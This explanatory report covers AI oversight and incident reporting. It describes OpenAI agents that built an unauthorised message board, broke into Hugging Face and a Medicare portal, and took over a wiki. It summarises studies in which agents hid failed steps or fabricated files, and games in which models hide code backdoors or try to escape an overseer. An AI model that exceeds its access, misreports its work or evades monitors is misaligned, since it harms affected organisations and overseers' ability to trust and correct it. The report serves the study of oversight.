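A warning can also stop much lower in an organisation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. The security team rebuilt the affected software, which happened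 to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new one, and three days later they had access to Hugging Face's systems.

For more than five weeks, one team had information that the people judging the July incident needed. OpenAI attributes this to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and its account contains no sign that anyone withheld the information. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. NASA's normal rule similarly required proof that a flight was safe.

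### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which the Act added, requires these companies to run an internal process for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with an officer or director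 whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The channel lets a warning bypass the employee's own manager, and the quarterly rule gives the board something close to the raw record. A company that showed its directors one reassuring line on a slide would struggle to argue that it had shared the disclosures. But the channel is narrow. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that it is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing AI risk. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who sees an agent leave a strange file on a server might not be a covered employee, and probably could not show that much danger.

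The law also protects covered employees who take such a concern to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, as well as to a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). They can sue the company if it retaliates, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

The company must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own description of what happened. Skadden gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public is the last tier in this reporting chain and learns the least. Public records laws do not cover the reports, so the public sees only an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out names.

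### Auditors and evaluators from outside

The case for auditing the reporting line to the board came from ordinary corporate governance. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett applied a model that many large firms already use. The teams that build a product manage its risks, a separate risk and compliance function checks them, and internal auditors check both. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he argued that auditors who report directly to the board could give it a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers a contact. He also warned that senior management could capture the auditors, who would then filter what the board hears as well.

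Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law has rules on the auditor's access and on what happens to the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The legal right of access distinguishes this audit from a report that management chooses to send, but no audit has yet tested how far that right extends.

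Law firms also describe the scope of the audit differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes it as compliance with the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini describe it more narrowly, as compliance with the law's framework requirements. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety framework without checking whether its anonymous channel works.

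Illinois also requires that channel, with monthly updates to the employee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the quarterly reports to officers and directors as summaries. If companies may meet the duty with summaries, whoever writes them can filter what officers and directors see. California's wording makes such filtering harder.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so if a company refuses to show its auditor a log, the auditor can complain or resign but cannot force the company to produce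 it.

The other promise was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works there all year could ask to see records that nobody had thought to report, but only if the agreement with the company allows it.

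An earlier review shows why the terms matter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's report on the incident counts more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The reviewers therefore had far more than a summary from management, but management chose which week they examined.

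A June 2026 executive order also seeks a month of federal access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials who can test a model depend less on the developer's description of it. But testing a finished model would not show them what it did during training, when agents first built the message board at OpenAI.

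### The Medicare portal: where the time went

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending as part of an internal test. It got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Australian government learned of the breach 12 weeks later.

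The table traces the news from the breach to the public announcement. Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these messages.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Where the news was |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | In OpenAI's stored records, where nobody had noticed it |
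| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | With OpenAI, whose security team had documented the breach |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | In an unread email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | With the agency, before the prime minister's office heard |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Within government, before the public announcement |

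The longest delay came before there was any report to filter. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to search its past runs for misconduct, a spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). That search, which OpenAI runs with help from AI models, covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The data had existed since June, but a record that large is of little use until someone knows what to look for. Australian government systems had also missed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

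OpenAI is responsible for the next 29 days of delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company told the Australian government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave the hearing much the same reason, and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. Wanting to be certain is an ordinary reason for a leader to hold a report. The company's own explanation does not show when the security team told the executives or who decided to wait. There is no evidence that anyone delayed the news to protect OpenAI.

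The way OpenAI reported the breach probably caused further delay. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where members of the public report such flaws. Although the email explained that a model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, the agency handled it as a routine tip, and its staff spent the first days checking that the flaw was real. Kwon conceded that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on the Guardian's coverage.

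The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Even then, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Government agencies can also be slow to report. A federal audit found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

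California's deadline would probably not have helped. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Opening files on a statistics portal does not fit any of these well. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Under that code, companies report to European authorities, and the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so the code could not have shortened the first 55 days.

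In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and Reuters reported that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already made public. Because there was no agreed definition of a reportable incident, the company could decide whether to disclose the episode by choosing how to classify it.

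OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework on 16 September. Any employee may flag a case, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outside party, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as complex. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, but that commitment is also voluntary. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

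## How accurately do AI agents report to the agents or people above them?

In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, AI agents often failed to report that a step had gone wrong. In a 2026 experiment, text that passed from one model to the next lost its caveats almost at once. Most of this evidence comes from single agents or simple chains, so it is a better guide to how reports in a tiered system can go wrong than to how often they do.

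A subagent repeatedly chooses an action, runs a tool such as a web search or a file reader, and reads the result. The log records each step, including any error messages. When the subagent finishes, it writes a short message, which is usually all the orchestrator sees. The orchestrator then summarises messages from several subagents, and a person may see only this summary. In that case, the person learns of an error only if the subagent mentions it and the orchestrator includes it in the summary.

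Suppose a subagent has to check 40 log files and cannot open three of them. If it reports that two files would not open, that is an error. If it describes the other 37 and leaves out the three to keep the message short, that is an omission. If it reports that it checked all 40, that is a false claim of success.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried tiered summarising on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They gave extra training to GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time. The model summarised small sections of a book and then summarised those summaries. As in Bartlett's chains, each later step works only from the previous version. Someone who has not read a novel cannot easily judge a summary of it, so the researchers used models trained on smaller parts of the task to help people give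 feedback on the whole. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents this as a test of how people could supervise AI systems on work that takes too long to check.

Anthropic has applied the same idea to monitoring a feature, released in October 2024, that lets its Claude models operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how the company summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, to give reviewers an overview of how people use the feature. They call the method promising but say it is early research with room to improve.

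Lost information is easier to measure when text passes along a single chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message, with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers ran 100 of these chains and tracked 26 details from the article.

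On average, about nine of the 26 details remained. The text shrank to about 50 words, even though there was no length limit. The model mostly omitted details rather than replacing them with invented ones. The instruction to share only the "important parts" encouraged some of these omissions. If the models in a monitoring system are told what to look for, they might keep more of what its reviewers need.

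The name of the city survived in every chain, but only 35% of the dates and 30% of the vote counts did. Hedges disappeared fastest, with half gone after one retelling. In the original article, a councilman argues that the budget is "likely to increase". Without the hedge, a reader could take his prediction as fact.

These chains lost about two thirds of the details in the first 20 steps and little more afterwards, so they do not fit Williamson's formula, in which each link loses the same share. Under that formula, a chain that ended with nine of 26 details after 100 steps would keep about 98.9% of them at each step and still have 21 after 20 steps. Tiered structures usually have only a few steps, and most of the loss in these chains came in the early steps. A three-tier system would therefore probably lose less in total than these chains did, but much more per step than their average.

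Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested what happens to expressions of certainty. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty). The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, but after 100 steps they all scored about 4.4, so tentative claims had become firmer and firm claims weaker. If reports on AI agents went the same way, one reviewer's near-certain alarm and another's vague suspicion would sound much the same to the committee. The committee could not correct for this by treating every report as more serious than it sounds, because some would have started out less serious.

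Disagreement also tended to disappear. A text with three views on how organisations should handle personal data kept, on average, fewer than one. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have counted some reworded views as lost. When political arguments competed in the same text, the strong ones survived while weaker but valid ones disappeared. A finding made by only one of nine reviewers could be dropped for the same reason.

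People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well. Ghafouri and Ferrara also asked a last copy of the model to rewrite each final message for a human reader. The rewrites recovered almost nothing that had been lost, because that copy had no access to the original article.

Other chains have changed facts instead of deleting them. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate short English documents into another language and back again, up to 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. With news articles, both models lost accuracy about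 five times as fast through Thai as through French.

An altered fact is harder to notice than a missing one, because the report still looks complete. Stricter instructions and a setting that makes the output less random each reduced the damage. Combining Llama and Mistral in one chain did not help with French. With Thai, the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. However, translation is a different task from reporting, and these models were small even at the time of the tests.

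### Information that agents do not share

The best-known evidence from systems with several agents comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, studied 150 records closely to define 14 types of failure, and built a labeling tool from a language model to classify records at scale. Withholding information made up 0.8% of the failures, and failing to ask for clarification made up about 7%.

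These figures suggest that agents rarely cause trouble by not sharing information, but the percentages are shares of all failures, so they would be small in any system that fails often for other reasons. The systems also made sharing easy. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that its agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so an agent could probably often find what another agent had left out of a message.

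*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers agents that each hold private information and may work for different people. It finds that failing to ask for clarification is a more serious problem among such agents. It is also harder to judge whether an agent should have withheld information, because an agent that works for one company may be right to keep that company's data from another company's agent. In a tiered oversight structure, withholding data this way could hide a problem from the committee, so designers would have to decide in advance which private facts a leader must still report to it.

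*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, for the same failure types. The judge, GPT-5 mini, found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations. The earlier 0.8% is a share of failures, not conversations, and one conversation can contain several failures, so the two figures don't conflict. After the researchers trained the models to work together better, agents ignored their teammates' input less often and were less likely to go ahead without asking for clarification, but the judge still found withholding in 18.7% of conversations.

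Agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even when they exchange messages, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a test built from recorded failures of multi-agent systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two examples from forecasting. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. Like NASA's single chart, that probability did not show how weak the evidence was. In the other, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and a correct minority view disappeared under the pressure to agree.

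Researchers usually collect these failures from runs that went wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorts such failures into types, looked only at discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Like the shuttle investigations, it started from bad outcomes, so it cannot show how often agents leave out the same information and still get the right answer.

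### Failures that agents do not report

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that agents can write reports that conceal failures, and cites Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They compare an agent's final report with the full record of its work. Let g be the task, R the report and τ the record. The function Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. "Agentic upward deception" occurs when

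Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

which means that the report looks like a success although the record shows a failure. The definition does not require that the agent intended to mislead anyone.

The researchers tested 11 models, from Llama 3.1 405B (2024) to GPT-5 (2025), on 200 ordinary tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law. Each task involved reading or downloading a file, and the researchers made sure something would go wrong. Nobody asked the agents to deceive anyone, and nobody put explicit pressure on them. An agent that guessed or made up data still counted as honest if it gave any sign that it had done so. The table shows how often the agents did not report the problem.

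| What went wrong | Average of the 11 models | Lowest and highest | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file would not open | 63% | 28% and 98% | 63% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | 55% and 90% | 75% |
| The file would not open, and the agent used a similar one instead | 54% | 3% and 90% | 43% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30% and 98% | 73% |
| The file did not exist online | about 60% | 0% and 83% | 0% |

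When the file they were asked to download did not exist, the models wrote a fake one and passed it off as the real download in about 45% of tasks. An orchestrator that checked only whether the file was there would have found the fake. The logs were more reliable than the reports. In one medical task, the log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose.

Some of these cases are closer to omission than to a false claim of success. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left the agent no room to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2 and from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5. The format explains about a quarter to almost half of the unreported failures in these tasks. In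 the rest, the agents could have mentioned the problem and did not. The result is also a reason not to limit leaders' reports to a vote or a score, unless the form has a place to say that the work could not be done.

Agents were also more likely to leave a failed download unreported when they had a second task to do afterwards. Without the second task, the share of unreported failures fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 90% to 76% for Kimi, but it hardly changed for GLM. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem promptly is easy to do and had a larger effect, reducing the share from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 78% to 30% for GLM.

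GPT-5's results suggest that training can help, but perhaps only in some situations. It never hid the problem when the file did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's specific work against deception. But when it could not get the file because it had no download tool, it failed to report this in 73% of tasks. It also often wrote a substitute file, which it honestly labelled as synthetic. In a tiered system, however, the orchestrator could drop that label from the next summary, as Gemini dropped half of the hedges in a single step.

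Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, so a model tends to give one even when it lacks the information. Error messages from tools are also short and easy to treat as minor. Neither explanation requires the agent to want a particular decision from its superior, so the results do not establish slanting in the sense used here, although the top tier would be misinformed either way.

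An agent's explanation of its work cannot replace the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) on models whose written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions. It also cites Yin and colleagues, who found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misstate what a tool had returned. So more capable models will not necessarily write more accurate reports. Developers have released several generations of models since Guo and colleagues ran their tests, and the rates in the table may not apply to these newer models.

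The tests also involved only one agent and one user, with no orchestrator in between. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that some behaviour appears only when agents work together, so tests of single agents may not predict it. An orchestrator might catch a false claim by opening the file itself, or it might leave out a warning that a subagent had included.

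Even so, the rate at which subagents hide failures matters more when one orchestrator relies on many of them. Suppose an orchestrator has nine subagents, each fails at its task one time in ten, and each hides 62.5% of its failures, the average when a file would not open. If the failures are independent, the orchestrator receives at least one false report of success in 44% of rounds. If the subagents hid only 25% of their failures, the best result Guo and colleagues achieved with explicit instructions, the figure would still be 20%.

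## Do extra tiers of AI overseers make oversight more reliable?

An extra tier of AI overseers can help when it takes a fresh look at the same case, but it helps much less when each overseer can be trusted only if the one before it did its job. In one 2025 study, up to six AI reviewers examined the same medical case and did slightly better than most other methods. In another 2025 study, a weak model oversaw a stronger one, which then oversaw one stronger still. When the difference in ability was large, the estimated chance that the whole chain would work was about one in two for one task and about one in ten for three others.

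### A medical review with three tiers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system that escalates cases through three tiers, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists share work in a hospital. A case first goes to a recruiter, an AI agent that lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a medical ethicist, and gives a reason for each choice. A router then assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 screens for obvious risks, Tier 2 reviews the case within a specialty, and Tier 3 resolves critical or ambiguous cases. Tier 1 has at most three agents, Tier 2 at most two and Tier 3 only one. Most cases get three or four agents in total.

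The experts are general-purpose language models instructed to play a role. If the "cardiologist" and the "nurse" run on the same model, they have the same medical knowledge and probably some of the same blind spots.

Each agent returns four things:

- a risk level (low, medium, high or critical)
- its confidence in that level, from 0 to 1
- its reasoning in writing
- a flag that says whether the case should go to a higher tier.

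Agents in the same tier can discuss a case before settling on a joint view. Each tier follows the "any one flags" rule, so one agent's flag triggers escalation even if the others disagree. But the tier above can refuse the case and send it back with feedback, and the case then goes no higher. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases that Tier 1 tried to escalate, and Tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from Tier 2. If these rates held for every case, a case that both lower tiers wanted to escalate would reach Tier 3 only about 60% of the time.

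A flag can also fail because no agent is there to receive it. The router decides at the start which tiers have agents, and the system does not add more later. If the router classified a case as simple and left Tier 2 empty, Tier 1 cannot escalate it.

Despite both problems, the flag still reaches the final decision-maker. When the tiers have finished, a final agent receives every individual opinion, each tier's joint result and summaries of the discussions, and then makes the decision. It is instructed to weigh the opinions by tier, confidence and quality of reasoning instead of averaging them, so it can act on a warning that a higher tier refused.

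In one example, a doctor who had prescribed the wrong drugs asked for a 50-word text message apologising to the patient, a 21-year-old woman with kidney failure and a pacemaker. The pharmacist in Tier 1 rated the risk as high and escalated the case. Tier 2 agreed, but told the pharmacist to name the possible drug interactions next time. The final agent raised the risk to critical and recommended an immediate investigation, a report to regulators and legal advice. The doctor had asked only for help with the wording, but the reviewers noticed that the patient might still be in danger.

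### How it compared with simpler methods

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of medical safety problems. MedSafetyBench contains unethical requests that a model should refuse. The red-teaming set comes from a workshop where participants tried to provoke unsafe, false or privacy-breaching answers. SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health, and Medical Triage has ethical choices about which patient to treat. MM-SafetyBench uses images designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

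The table shows the results when every agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedSafetyBench scores range from 1 to 5, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | One model, no help | Majority vote of five agents | One model playing all three tiers | Best alternative of any kind | Three-tier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | 4.42 | 4.12 | 4.49 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
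| SafetyBench | 90.8 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical Triage | 53.2 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 84.7 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

The paper's first version claims that the tiered system had the best result on four of the five tests, but the count depends on the model. It came first on all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on four with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. With OpenAI's o3, it came first on three and tied on a fourth. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

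Kim and colleagues define the MedSafetyBench score as harmfulness, so a lower number should be safer, but they rank higher numbers as better. By that definition, their system would be the most harmful in the table. They more likely reversed the scale without saying so, because they also describe increases in this score as improvements when they add features to the system. The problem also affects their test of which tier contributes most, which uses the same benchmark.

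Several of the leads are small. The SafetyBench test used 200 questions, so a lead of 0.7 percentage points is one or two questions, well within the reported margin of about two points. The four-point lead in red teaming is only slightly larger than its margin of 3.8. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. AI models also graded the answers in red teaming and MedSafetyBench, and a grader may prefer the longer, more cautious answers that a group of reviewers tends to produce.

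The comparison with one model playing all three tiers is more informative, because that model gets similar instructions but produces the whole review by itself. Separate agents did about seven points better in red teaming and triage, five points better on SafetyBench and one point better on MM-SafetyBench. Having separate agents seems to help, but they also use more computing power, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from that.

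A majority vote of five agents barely improved on a single model in triage and did worse on three other tests. In triage, the single model was right 53% of the time. By Condorcet's formula, five independent judges with that accuracy would be right only about 56% of the time, so a small gain is to be expected. On SafetyBench, the single model was right 90.8% of the time. Five independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 99% of the time, but the vote scored 85.2%. Five agents running on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their votes add little.

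In another triage test, the tiered system's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then fell slightly as more were added. Majority voting levelled off at about 63% after three or four agents. The comparison gives the tiered system an advantage, because Kim and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the agents among tiers and kept the best result for each number of agents, while majority voting has only one possible arrangement.

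Extra reviewers also take time and money. On sample cases from the five tests, the tiered system took about 19 seconds on average, compared with under four for a single model. It also cost about six times as much, but that was only around a tenth of a cent per case, so the delay would matter more for many uses.

### Why the lowest tier matters most

Removing the agents from any one tier lowered the score on MedSafetyBench. The score fell most without Tier 1 and least without Tier 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first tier is the critical filter, but the test removed three agents from Tier 1, two from Tier 2 and one from Tier 3. Some of the pattern may reflect how many agents were missing. A fairer test would have removed one agent from each tier in turn.

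Kim and colleagues found more direct support for this conclusion in another experiment, where they ran the system with models of unequal ability, such as GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3, in different orders. With the strongest models in Tier 1 and the weakest in Tier 3, the system did nearly as well as with the strongest models in every tier. The reverse order was less safe. Organisations usually put their most experienced people at the top, which by this result would be the wrong way round.

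The likely reason is that Tier 1 gives an opinion on nearly every case, while higher tiers see only the cases flagged below them. An extra tier can correct a wrong judgement about a flagged case, but even a brilliant specialist there cannot catch a danger that everyone below has missed.

The final agent's access to all the opinions probably matters too. Suppose a strong model recognises 90% of dangerous cases and a weak one 60%, independently of each other. If the system acts only when both tiers flag a case, it catches 54% of dangerous cases (0.9 × 0.6) whichever model is at the bottom. If the final agent instead acts on every flag from Tier 1, including those Tier 2 rejected, the system catches 90% with the strong model at the bottom and 60% with the weak one there. Kim and colleagues' final agent weighs the opinions, so its results should fall between these extremes. A company might gain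 much less from putting its best reviewers at the bottom if its committee saw only what the tier below had accepted.

Letting agents talk to one another had a small effect. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the MedSafetyBench score rose from 4.81 to 4.91 when agents in the same tier could discuss a case, to 4.89 when neighbouring tiers could, and to 4.93 with both kinds of discussion.

### When some reviewers play down the risk

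Kim and colleagues also added agents told to prefer low risk ratings, justify doing too little and resist escalating a case unless absolutely necessary. This is close to slanting. As the share of these agents grew, the system's safety score fell, but it stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, under the same pressure.

The escalation rule explains part of this resistance. Suppose three reviewers in Tier 1 would each independently flag 70% of dangerous cases. If one of them never flags anything, at least one of the other two will still flag 91% of those cases. Under majority rule, both of the others would have to flag a case, which would happen in 49% of them.

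That protection depends on where the biased agent sits. In Tier 1 it can only withhold its own flag, but in Tier 2 or Tier 3 it can help refuse cases that others have escalated. Tier 3 has only one agent, so a biased one could refuse everything. The published experiments vary the share of biased agents but do not separate them by tier, so they do not show how much damage a biased agent could do in Tier 3.

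The biased agents also could not alter what others had written, so the final agent still received the honest reviewers' ratings and reasons in full and could compare them with the biased ones. In the structures described in earlier sections, a leader who plays down risk may be the next tier's only source.

### What doctors added

In a further study of 20 triage cases, six doctors first decided each case themselves, then saw the system's recommendation and a flowchart of how each agent had rated the risk and whether it had escalated the case. They could also comment on individual agents. The system was right in eight cases (40%) without the doctors' feedback and 12 (60%) with it. The doctors averaged 51.8% when deciding alone.

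The doctors' feedback corrected four wrong answers, left eight others wrong, and spoiled none of the right ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence that feedback helps. If each change were as likely to make an answer worse as better, all four would be improvements about one time in 16.

The doctors' low average may partly reflect how the task defines a right answer. In the triage benchmark, the right answer is the one that fits a stated value, such as fairness or doing the most good overall, and doctors can reasonably disagree about that. If the 20 cases were marked the same way, a score of 60% measures agreement with a chosen value more than medical skill.

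Kim and colleagues measured how closely the doctors' ratings of the system agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near zero mean almost none. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a person needed to review a case (0.61), little on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether the system had dealt with the main risks (−0.10). The study therefore provides some evidence that the system chooses the right cases for human review, but very little that its decisions are safe.

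When the system flagged a case for human review, its agents tended to report higher confidence than usual. Most opinions with a confidence above 0.9 were about cases the agents had rated as high or critical risk. The system seems to flag cases when the stakes look high, rather than when its confidence is low. That is sensible when it has assessed the case correctly, but an agent that confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk gives no sign that anyone should check it.

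### A chain in which each model oversees the next

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study tiers as a way to get from a weak AI model that people trust to a much stronger one that they cannot check themselves. People could have the weak model oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, they trust the second model and have it oversee a third, and so on until they reach the model they want. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Several AI companies' research plans include some version of it.

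To estimate how often it would work, Engels and colleagues had models play games against each other. One player, the Guard, is the overseer. The other, the Houdini, tries to get past it. Each model received one score for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the chance that the Guard wins is

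1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

A third score, for the model's general ability, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Engels and colleagues expected skill in each game to stay constant until general ability reached some minimum, then rise steadily until the model played as well as the game allows. Skill in a simple counting game, for which the perfect strategy is known, roughly followed this pattern.

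They used four games as models of oversight:

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard judges which answer is right.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting before it has eliminated too many of them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program. The program must still pass its normal tests but fail on an input that the Houdini has chosen, and the Guard inspects the code for anything suspicious.
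- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while the Guard tries to stop it. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape succeeded.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more persuasive debaters, which is good news for oversight. Wargames showed a similar pattern. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the Guards (the overseers) improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis (the attackers) improved much faster than the Guards. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than working ones from weaker models.

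### Why there is a best number of steps

A chain of overseers works only if every step succeeds. If one Guard fails, people will trust a model they should not, and that model will oversee the next. The chance that the whole chain works is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step, as in Williamson's formula for control loss.

But adding steps also makes each one more reliable, because each Guard faces an opponent closer to its own level. Williamson's formula keeps the reliability of each link fixed, so it leaves out this effect. The best number of steps is the point beyond which the gain from smaller differences in level no longer makes up for the extra chance of failure.

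In the simplest version of the model, skill in the game rises one point for each point of general ability, for Guards and Houdinis alike. Let D be the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final model, n the number of steps, and a the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that the chain works is then

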